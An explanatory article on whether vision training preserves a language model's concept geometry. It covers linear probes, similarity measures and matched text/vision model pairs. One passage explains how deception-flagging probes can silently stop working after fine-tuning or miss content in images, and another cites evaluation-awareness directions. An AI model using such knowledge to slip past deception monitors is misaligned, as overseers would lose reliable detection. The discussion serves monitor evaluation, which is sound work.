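# Whether a language model's concept geometry survives the addition of a vision encoder, and how linguistic probes test it

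## Concept geometry and how a vision encoder is attached

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu et al., 2025) describes the common method of building one, which is to add an image encoder to an existing language model and train the combination on images paired with text. The language model inside a VLM is called its language backbone. A VLM and the text-only model it came from form a matched pair.

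A text-trained language model represents concepts as vectors, or lists of numbers, and researchers have found many regularities in how these vectors are arranged. For instance, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is often roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Concept geometry is this arrangement of directions, distances, clusters and subspaces. Training on images might preserve, distort or overwrite it, depending largely on how developers connect the vision encoder.

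### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the parts. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which supplies a learned starting vector. A stack of layers follows. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then works on the result at that one position. Both blocks add to what is already there:

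new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different subspaces without interfering. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

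At the end comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each candidate next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the final residual-stream vector, and turns the scores into probabilities. Writing λ(x) for the final vector after text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, the rule is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The axes of these spaces are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make a stronger point about the final layer. One can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y), for any invertible matrix A, and multiply every λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A without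 changing any of the probabilities. This generally changes the angles between concept vectors, so a model's outputs do not determine its geometry.

Matched pairs avoid part of this difficulty. The VLM starts training with the text model's matrices, so the two models initially share the same axes, which separately trained models do not. A researcher can therefore look for a direction from one model in the other.

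### Dog, mammal, animal

If the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "tiger" lie closer to one another than to the vector for "parrot", the three mammals form a cluster. A vector is a direction for animal if it has a large dot product with the vectors for all four words and a dot product near zero with those for "table" and "justice". Several directions together span a subspace, such as the plane spanned by the animal and mammal directions.

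*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives how concept vectors should be arranged if each concept has a direction that changes only that concept. Under the probability rule above, the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" equal λ · (γ(dog) − γ(cat)). Adding α times the animal vector to λ changes these log-odds by α times the dot product of the animal vector with γ(dog) − γ(cat). A pure animal direction should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat", so that dot product must be zero. "Dog" and "cat" are therefore equally animal, in the sense that both have the same dot product with the animal vector.

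The same reasoning applies one level up. Pushing towards animal should not favour mammals over birds, so the difference between the mammal and bird vectors has to be perpendicular to the animal vector. Hierarchical relations therefore appear as right angles. A set of concepts such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a solid with one concept vector at each corner. For four concepts, this is a tetrahedron.

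They tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, after whitening them, which rescales the vectors so that their spread is equal in all directions. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each concept from some of its words and projected the held-out words onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. For the nouns, held-out words had values near 1 and random words had values near 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings so that vectors no longer belonged to their words. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

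The right angles are weaker evidence than the projections. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality and the polytopes turn up practically everywhere, including where they should not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that whitening can produce the same effect. So finding mammal-versus-bird still perpendicular to animal after vision training would be weak evidence that the geometry survived. Held-out words are much less likely to land by chance where their concept predicts.

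### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch noticed that people use the phrase for at least three claims:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier or regression trained on the model's vectors, can read the concept off, for example whether the output will be in French or English.
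- Intervention: adding a suitable vector, a steering vector, changes the concept and leaves others alone, so that the output turns from English to French without also turning from male to female.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" examines three senses in which a language model can represent a concept linearly: as a direction shared by the differences between word pairs, as a value a linear probe can measure, and as a vector that can be added to steer the model's output. The paper proves that a suitable choice of inner product (the rule for measuring lengths and angles) unites the three, and reports supporting evidence from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The proof covers only the last layer.

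The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven, and its strongest form is false. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. They cite work showing that GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which contradicts the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are directions. The proofs concern the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and the reason for this is an open problem.

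The result also depends on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The same should hold for any claim that a VLM has kept or lost a concept.

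Two further complications affect matched pairs. The first is that models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, in which the network stores features in almost perpendicular directions that interfere with one another somewhat. Features are therefore not cleanly separated even in the text model, before vision is added. The second complication is that "the same" geometry can be defined in different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If vision training applied the same rotation to every vector in a layer, all distances and clusters would survive and some similarity scores would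 not change, but a probe built on the old axes could fail completely.

### How an image gets in

*MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) follows the widely used recipe of the open model LLaVA and describes the steps in order.

The image encoder, here a version of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), first turns a picture into 576 vectors. The language backbone cannot use these vectors directly, so a connector, in this case a small two-layer network, converts them into vectors it can use. The backbone then processes the converted vectors together with the text token embeddings, and in the same way, although they do not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

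Training then has two stages. In the first, alignment, Tu and colleagues train only the connector, on about 558,000 image-text pairs, and keep the encoder and language model fixed. In the second, instruction tuning, they also update the language model's weights, training it to follow instructions, many of them about images. Each instruction-tuning run used 186,000 examples.

### Four designs

VLMs differ in what happens to the language weights, and this decides whether the geometry for text inputs can change at all.

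If training stops after the alignment stage, the backbone is still frozen and only the connector has been trained. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained only a single linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter text model. With the CLIP encoder, the result was competitive at captioning and visual question answering with MAGMA, a comparable model that also tunes the encoder and the language side. The geometry of such a model cannot change for text-only inputs, because the same tokens pass through the same matrices and yield the same vectors. Any difference that an experiment reports for these inputs must therefore come from the measurement. When a sentence follows an image, however, attention carries information from the image positions into the words, so their vectors do differ.

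The second design also freezes the backbone, but it inserts new cross-attention layers between the existing ones so that text positions can attend directly to the encoder's output. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision is the main open example. Without an image, the new layers contribute nothing, so the geometry for text inputs again cannot change.

Most open VLMs belong to a third group, in which developers fine-tune some or all of the language weights. Besides LLaVA, it includes Google's PaliGemma 2 (built on Gemma 2), Idefics3 (built on Llama 3.1) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2025, built on Qwen3). Fine-tuning can change the geometry, and the size of the change has to be measured. Even partial tuning can change it. MAGMA, for example, trains adapters, which are small extra layers inside the attention blocks of GPT-J. Because the adapters act on every token, they can also shift the vectors for plain text.

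Tu and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of training changes how the model processes text. Their checkpoint from the end of the alignment stage still has the original language weights, so it is a fair baseline. For the model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the score on CosmosQA, a text-only test of reading and common sense, fell from 76.7 to 59.5 after instruction tuning on a mixture with 6% text-only data, but stayed at 76.7 with 75% text-only data. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the score rose from 39.8 to 50.5 with the 6% mixture and to 58.2 with the 75% mixture.

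These scores measure behaviour, so they do not show what changed inside the model. A model could keep its concept vectors intact and still get worse at answering in the expected form. The scores do show that the mix of training data matters a great deal, so a difference between a fine-tuned VLM and its text-only partner may come as much from the text in the new data as from the images.

In the fourth design, the model learns from images and text together from early in its training. Gan and colleagues mention such models as exceptions to the usual practice. Meta's Chameleon (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) are examples. These models never had a finished text-only geometry and have no text-only partner for comparison, so the question of whether their geometry survived is not well formed. One could train a text-only twin from scratch on the same text, but its axes would be unrelated to the VLM's, so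 only comparisons that ignore rotation would make sense. The matched-pair evidence therefore comes from the other three designs, and extending it to natively multimodal models requires an extra assumption.

### Three separate questions

Saying that a VLM has "kept its concepts" can mean different things. One is that the geometry for text inputs is unchanged. We can test this by giving both models of a matched pair the sentence "the dog slept" and checking whether the VLM's vectors stand in the same relations to one another as the original language model's, or even lie along the same directions.

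Vision training could also change how the model uses that geometry. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the route from the input to the internal vector) from its use (the route from the vector to the output). A probe tests only formation. After vision training, the animal direction might be unchanged in a middle layer while later layers give it more or less weight. Detecting this requires an intervention, such as changing the vector and watching the output. If the backbone is frozen and the input is only text, neither route can change.

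Freezing the language model preserves its text geometry but does not guarantee that image inputs will use it. A photograph of a dog may not move the internal vectors along the directions that the word "dog" would. When Merullo and colleagues replaced CLIP with BEIT, an encoder trained without any language data, the images mostly conveyed coarse visual properties, and GPT-J struggled to name the exact kind of thing shown. The images reached only part of the text geometry, even though GPT-J's weights were unchanged.

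The answers matter in practice because interpretability tools are expensive and mostly exist for text models. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gan and colleagues call SAEs very costly to train. They reused public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to steer PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3. This can work only if the directions keep at least some of their meaning after vision training.

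The same issue has higher stakes for monitors. Suppose a company runs a linear probe on its text model to flag deceptive answers, then ships a VLM built on that model. If fine-tuning has moved the direction the probe reads, the probe may keep producing plausible scores that no longer track deception. If the direction has not moved but images do not activate it the way text does, the probe will pass every check on written prompts but could still miss the same content in a screenshot.

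## How probes and similarity scores measure preservation

The company in the last example trained a probe on its text model and kept using it after switching to the VLM. Many probing studies instead train a new probe for each model. A concept can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and scores that compare whole sets of vectors can give a different result from either.

### Training a linear probe

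Suppose we want to know whether layer 15 of a model distinguishes animals from other things. We give the model sentences that contain labelled words, record the residual-stream vector h at each of those words, and leave the model's own weights alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per label, b has one number per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct labels become more probable. With only two labels, the probe reduces to one direction w and one offset b, and it predicts "animal" when w · h + b is above zero. The score depends only on the position of h along w, so moving h any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

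A probe's accuracy has to be measured on examples left out of its training, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred vectors, even a random one. The choice of held-out examples also matters. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt together with their counterparts, so a probe could not succeed by having trained on prompts of the same type. For a concept such as animal, the equivalent is to train on "dog" and "cat" and test on "tiger".

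To refit a probe, the researcher repeats the whole training procedure on the VLM's vectors, so A and b can change. Refitting tests whether the information is still linearly readable. To transfer a probe, the researcher keeps A and b from the text-only model and applies them to the VLM's vectors at the same layer. Transferring tests whether the same direction still encodes the concept.

Researchers often standardise vectors before training a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Tsatsos treats these means and deviations as part of the probe and carries them over from the base model. Recomputing them on the new model is an easy mistake when transferring a probe. It partly refits the probe and hides any shift between the two models.

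### Comparing whole sets of vectors

Both kinds of probe need labels and test one property at a time. Other measures compare the arrangement of many words at once, or compare a single direction without training a classifier.

The simplest similarity score is the cosine of the angle between a concept's directions in the two models. In each model, the direction for "animal" is the average vector for animal words minus the average vector for non-animal words. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Adding the same vector to every word's vector doesn't change the cosine, because it cancels in the subtraction, and neither does rescaling the whole space. Rotating one model's space does change it, unless the rotation leaves that direction fixed. The comparison makes sense for matched pairs because the two models start with the same axes.

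Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models without using their axes. It computes the similarity between every pair of words in each model, which gives 4,950 values per model for 100 words. It then ranks the values within each model and correlates the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) applies RSA to matched pairs of models, using cosines in a space transformed by Park and colleagues' causal inner product.

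Rotating or rescaling one model's vectors leaves RSA at 1, provided the similarity between two words does not depend on the axes. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives this condition and notes that the ranking step removes the scale. Because RSA compares only the ranking of similarities, it also misses any distortion that preserves that ranking. For example, similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 could be compressed to between 0.90 and 0.95 without changing the score. If every word vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction, RSA can detect the shift using cosines, which measure angles from the origin, but not using distances between words, which stay the same.

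Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the actual sizes of the similarities instead of their ranks. Let X hold the text model's vectors, one row per word, and let Y hold the VLM's vectors for the same words. Subtract the average from each column of both. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend for comparing networks, is

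CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives a helpful interpretation: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables of dot products, treated as two long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotation, overall rescaling and a constant shift all leave it unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does not.

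Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should respond to such stretching. They prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same result for every set of vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are items. Such a score would therefore be useless for comparing representations of 500 words in 4,096 dimensions.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

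distance = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

This distance ignores rotation by design. It also ignores a shift if researchers centre both sets first, and overall scale if they rescale the sets to the same size. For a matched pair, the size of the rotation Q also helps show how the geometry changed. If the distance is already small without any rotation, the VLM has kept the old axes. If it becomes small only with a large rotation, the words have kept their relations to one another, but a transferred probe may fail. Researchers should fit Q on some of the words and check it on others, since a rotation in thousands of dimensions can overfit.

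### Four words in a plane

A two-dimensional model shows how these measures can disagree. It represents "dog" as (1, 0.2), "cat" as (1, −0.2), "table" as (−1, 0.2) and "chair" as (−1, −0.2). The probe classifies a word as an animal if its first number, x, is positive. It gets all four right.

Rotating all four points by 90 degrees anticlockwise moves "dog" to (−0.2, 1), "cat" to (0.2, 1), "table" to (−0.2, −1) and "chair" to (0.2, −1). The transferred probe still uses x, so it classifies only "cat" and "table" correctly and scores 2 of 4. A refitted probe uses y and scores 4 of 4. The rotation does not change the angles between words, so RSA on cosines is 1. However, the direction from the average non-animal to the average animal turns from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.

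Go back to the original positions and add (3, 0) to every word instead. "Dog" and "cat" are now at (4, 0.2) and (4, −0.2), and "table" and "chair" at (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). The transferred probe sees four positive values of x and calls everything an animal, which again gives 2 of 4. A refitted probe moves the threshold to 3 and gets 4 of 4. The direction between the class averages is still (2, 0), and CKA is 1 because centring removes the shift. The cosines, though, have changed a great deal:

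| Pair | Cosine before | Rank before | Cosine after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.923 | 5.5 | 0.995 | 4 |
| table–chair | 0.923 | 5.5 | 0.980 | 1 |
| dog–table | −0.923 | 3.5 | 0.999 | 5.5 |
| cat–chair | −0.923 | 3.5 | 0.999 | 5.5 |
| dog–chair | −1 | 1.5 | 0.989 | 2.5 |
| cat–table | −1 | 1.5 | 0.989 | 2.5 |

Tied pairs share the average of their ranks. The mean rank is 3.5, so Spearman's correlation is proportional to (2)(0.5) + (2)(−2.5) + (0)(2) + (0)(2) + (−2)(−1) + (−2)(−1) = 0. "Dog" now has a higher cosine similarity to "table" than to "cat", although the words have not moved relative to one another.

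A third change, multiplying each word's second number by ten, has the opposite effect. It moves "dog" to (1, 2) and "cat" to (1, −2). Both probes are still correct for every word, but the similarity scores that compare whole sets of vectors fall.

| Measure | Rotate by 90° | Add (3, 0) | Stretch second number tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Refitted probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
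| Cosine between old and new animal directions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA on cosines | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Procrustes distance after centring | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

Whether the geometry counts as "preserved" depends on the measure. If a paper reports only RSA on cosines, the rotated model could appear unchanged and the shifted model completely rearranged, even though the old probe fails equally badly on both.

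CKA can also stay high when a distinction between concepts is lost. Setting the second coordinate of every word in the original example to zero puts "dog" and "cat" at the same point, so no probe can tell them apart. CKA is still 0.999, because nearly all the variation between the words is in the first coordinate. In a real model, a few strong directions could keep CKA close to 1 even if a fine distinction disappeared, such as that between two breeds of dog. Probes for specific concepts are therefore useful even when overall similarity is very high.

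### What happens in trained models

Text-only fine-tuning suggests what to expect from matched pairs. Tsatsos compared four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the transferred probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

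A probe can work almost as well as before even after the gap between two classes rotates by 30 degrees. This is largely because turning the gap by an angle θ shrinks its component along the old direction by a factor of cos θ, and the cosine of 35 degrees is still 0.82. The reasoning models kept 88–98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82–86% that rotation alone would have left.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect when a threshold no longer fits them. In the four-word example, adding (3, 0) leaves the AUC at 1 while accuracy falls to 2 of 4. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score should therefore be evaluated with both AUC and accuracy.

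A probe trained on the original model can outperform the new model's own probe, which is the usual standard for comparison. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested probes that distinguish true from false statements on Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. On the tuned model, the base model's probe scored 95.8% for statements about cities, and the tuned model's own probe scored 95.9%. For Spanish–English translations, the base model's probe scored higher, at 88.8% compared with 84.1%. Each test used a kind of statement that was missing from the probes' training data, so training a probe on the tuned model didn't guarantee an advantage.

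The gap between transferring a probe and refitting it is clearer across separately trained models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on those about programming code and natural languages. Retraining them on the same features restored their performance, so the information was present but the old weights no longer decoded it correctly.

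Similarity scores are poor predictors of what a probe can read. Shkolnikov (2026) compared eight image encoders by how well a linear probe could recover the joint angles of a hand from a photograph. Across all 28 pairs of encoders, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy was only 0.03. SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41, yet their probes explained 55.9% and 55.1% of the variation in joint angles. Shkolnikov suggests this is partly because five joint angles take up little room in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so many different arrangements can contain them. These encoders did not start from common weights, and pairs that do may behave differently, but a change in CKA is not a measure of lost information.

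### Did the probe learn the concept by itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

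A linear probe on ELMo's representations reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

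Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of vectors. ELMo's first layer gave better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is which. The same could happen when comparing a text model with its VLM, so a difference of half a point in accuracy means little without a control.

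*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build their control tasks. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control task rather trivial and unlike language. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as an absolute number, but it is weaker for a matched pair, where both models are tested with the same random labels and only the difference between them matters.

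The control also has to test for the specific shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. For concepts in text, the obvious shortcut is the wording, so Tsatsos trained a classifier on the prompts' characters alone. The probes beat this classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on the original prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on prompts from other sources.

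Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easiest to run, she sends the first small block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the total length is

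L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(labels in the next block | their vectors, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The message is short if the vectors separate the labels cleanly, because the probe then predicts well after a few examples. It is long if the probe has to memorise the labels, even when the final accuracy is high. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels had a longer description length (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

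For a matched pair, description length could reveal damage that accuracy misses. Two refitted probes might both reach 97% accuracy, but the one on the VLM might need ten times as many examples. The concept would still be readable in the VLM, but less cleanly laid out.

Hewitt and Liang's results also bear on the choice between linear and non-linear probes. A non-linear probe can find information that no straight boundary separates, but it can also learn the concept from raw word identities. Concept geometry concerns directions and subspaces, so a linear probe is the natural choice. A small non-linear probe is a useful second step. If the linear probe fails on the VLM but the non-linear one succeeds on held-out words, the information has survived in a different form. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* and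 drew the same conclusions from each.

### Readable but unused

Even a perfectly accurate probe for a property cannot show that the model uses that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, uses certain properties by erasing them from its vectors. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the stripped vectors and, as a comparison, from vectors with the same number of random directions removed.

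BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut this to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so BERT seems to rely on parts of speech. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer rely on it at the end.

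The random comparison separates the effect of erasing a property from the effect of removing dimensions. Erasing dependency labels (the grammatical role each word plays, such as subject or object) had the largest apparent effect, lowering accuracy to 7%. But it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the model. That finding rests on six properties, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use.

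VLMs have the same gap between what a probe can recover and what the model writes. On the hand photographs, Shkolnikov's probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 7.3 degrees on average, while the model's best written answers were off by 20.0. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced the error in the written answers to 7.5 degrees. The model already encoded the joint angles, and it needed only a little training to give them in its answers.

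In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock found this pattern in text models by comparing six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training fixed their answers. To find the source of the improvement, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. From about the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the states at the positions after the statement, where the question and answer are. In earlier layers, the statement's own representation also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested.

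A probe on the words of the statement would therefore have missed most of the change. In another experiment, Laubrock expanded the fine-tuning data with 2,000 labelled judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a text. This moved the models' answers toward the labels but barely affected probes on the text itself. Vision instruction tuning uses far more examples, so a VLM could easily answer text questions differently from its text-only partner while every probe on the concept words gives the same result.

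### Controls for a matched pair

A study that wants to attribute a difference to vision training needs several comparisons besides the pair itself.

- A randomly initialised model. Random networks still pass on information about which words they received, and probes can exploit it. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, a probe still labelled parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model. The description lengths were further apart, at 294 and 192 kilobits. If a VLM's probe scores no better than this baseline, it says nothing about learned geometry.

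- A pair whose language weights did not change, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Any difference that a measure reports here for plain text comes from the software, the numerical precision, the prompt or random sampling, and a difference of that size in another pair is not evidence of change.

- A text-only fine-tune of similar size. This means training the same language model for as many steps, on comparable text, with no images. Kinds of training differ enormously in how far they move a model: the reasoning models in Tsatsos's study had activations with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 to the base model's, while models trained only by reinforcement learning stayed above 0.999. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions that had nothing to do with safety, and in the reasoning models they rotated about as much as the safety direction did. If vision training turns the animal direction by 25 degrees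 and text training does the same, the images have no special effect to explain.

- Identical prompts and templates. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model is being tested, wrapping the same task text in different wordings. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is roughly twice the largest rotation Tsatsos found after fine-tuning, and here the model had not changed at all.

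The last control is difficult because a VLM often comes with a different chat template from its text-only partner. Tsatsos used plain text with no template, which guarantees the same tokens for both models but is unlike the input that a chat model normally receives. Running the comparison both on plain text and with a single fixed template would show whether the result depends on the input format.

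## Taxonomic knowledge in seven matched pairs

Vision training could change how well a model applies its knowledge of categories without changing the knowledge itself. Qin and colleagues tested for both kinds of change in seven matched pairs, using questions that depend on facts such as "dogs are mammals". Every question is plain text, so the VLMs had no image to help them.

Qin and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in which training on images lowered scores on language tasks or made no substantial difference. The VLM Molmo, for instance, does worse than its text-only partner on MMLU. Qin and colleagues thought an improvement was more likely in taxonomic knowledge, because members of a narrow category tend to look alike.

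### Turning image questions into text

The starting point was GQA, an existing dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in it along with their attributes and relations. Qin and colleagues made a text-only version, TaxonomiGQA, in three steps:

1. They filled hand-written templates from the scene graph to describe the scene in words, as in "There is a dog on a yellow surfing board."
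2. They replaced the object in the question with each of its hypernyms, the broader categories that contain it. "Are there any dogs?" became a question about canines, then mammals, vertebrates and animals. ("Dog" is a hyponym of each of these.)
3. For every question they wrote four negative samples, which ask about something that is absent from the scene and is not a hypernym of the object, such as fruit.

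The hypernyms come from WordNet, minus very abstract ones such as "entity". The dataset includes only questions whose object shares no hypernym with anything else in the scene, because a question about a mammal would be ambiguous if the scene also contained a cat. This left 9,334 original questions about 1,342 scenes and 20,270 versions that use a hypernym. Adding four negative samples for each of these questions brings the total to 148,020, covering 276 hyponym–hypernym pairs.

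A question and its four negative samples form one item, and the model has to answer all five correctly to get the item right. Random guessing would succeed on about 3% of items. Write cᵢ = 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if not, cᵢⱼ for the same item with its j-th hypernym, kᵢ for the number of hypernyms and N for the number of original items. The three metrics are then

overall accuracy = Σᵢ (cᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ) / (N + Σᵢ kᵢ)

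conditional accuracy = Σᵢ cᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢkᵢ

hierarchical consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Suppose a model gets the items for "dog", "canine", "mammal" and "vertebrate" right but misses "animal". Its overall accuracy on this chain is 4 of 5. Its conditional accuracy, which counts only the hypernym items that follow a correct original, is 3 of 4. Its hierarchical consistency is 0, because every item in the chain must be correct.

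Conditional accuracy can reward a model for always answering no. In about 40% of the items, no is the right answer to all five questions, as when the dog is brown and the question asks about white ones. A model that always answered no would get only those items right, so its overall accuracy would be about 40% but its conditional accuracy would be 100%. The VLMs do not behave this way, since they answer 89–99% of the original questions correctly when the negative samples are excluded. But a text model that answers yes too often would lose points on all three metrics for reasons unrelated to categories.

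### Better answers without any images

Six of the seven VLMs beat their text-only partners. The advantage was clearest for Qwen2.5-VL, especially on conditional accuracy and hierarchical consistency. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did worse than Vicuna, the chat model it was built on.

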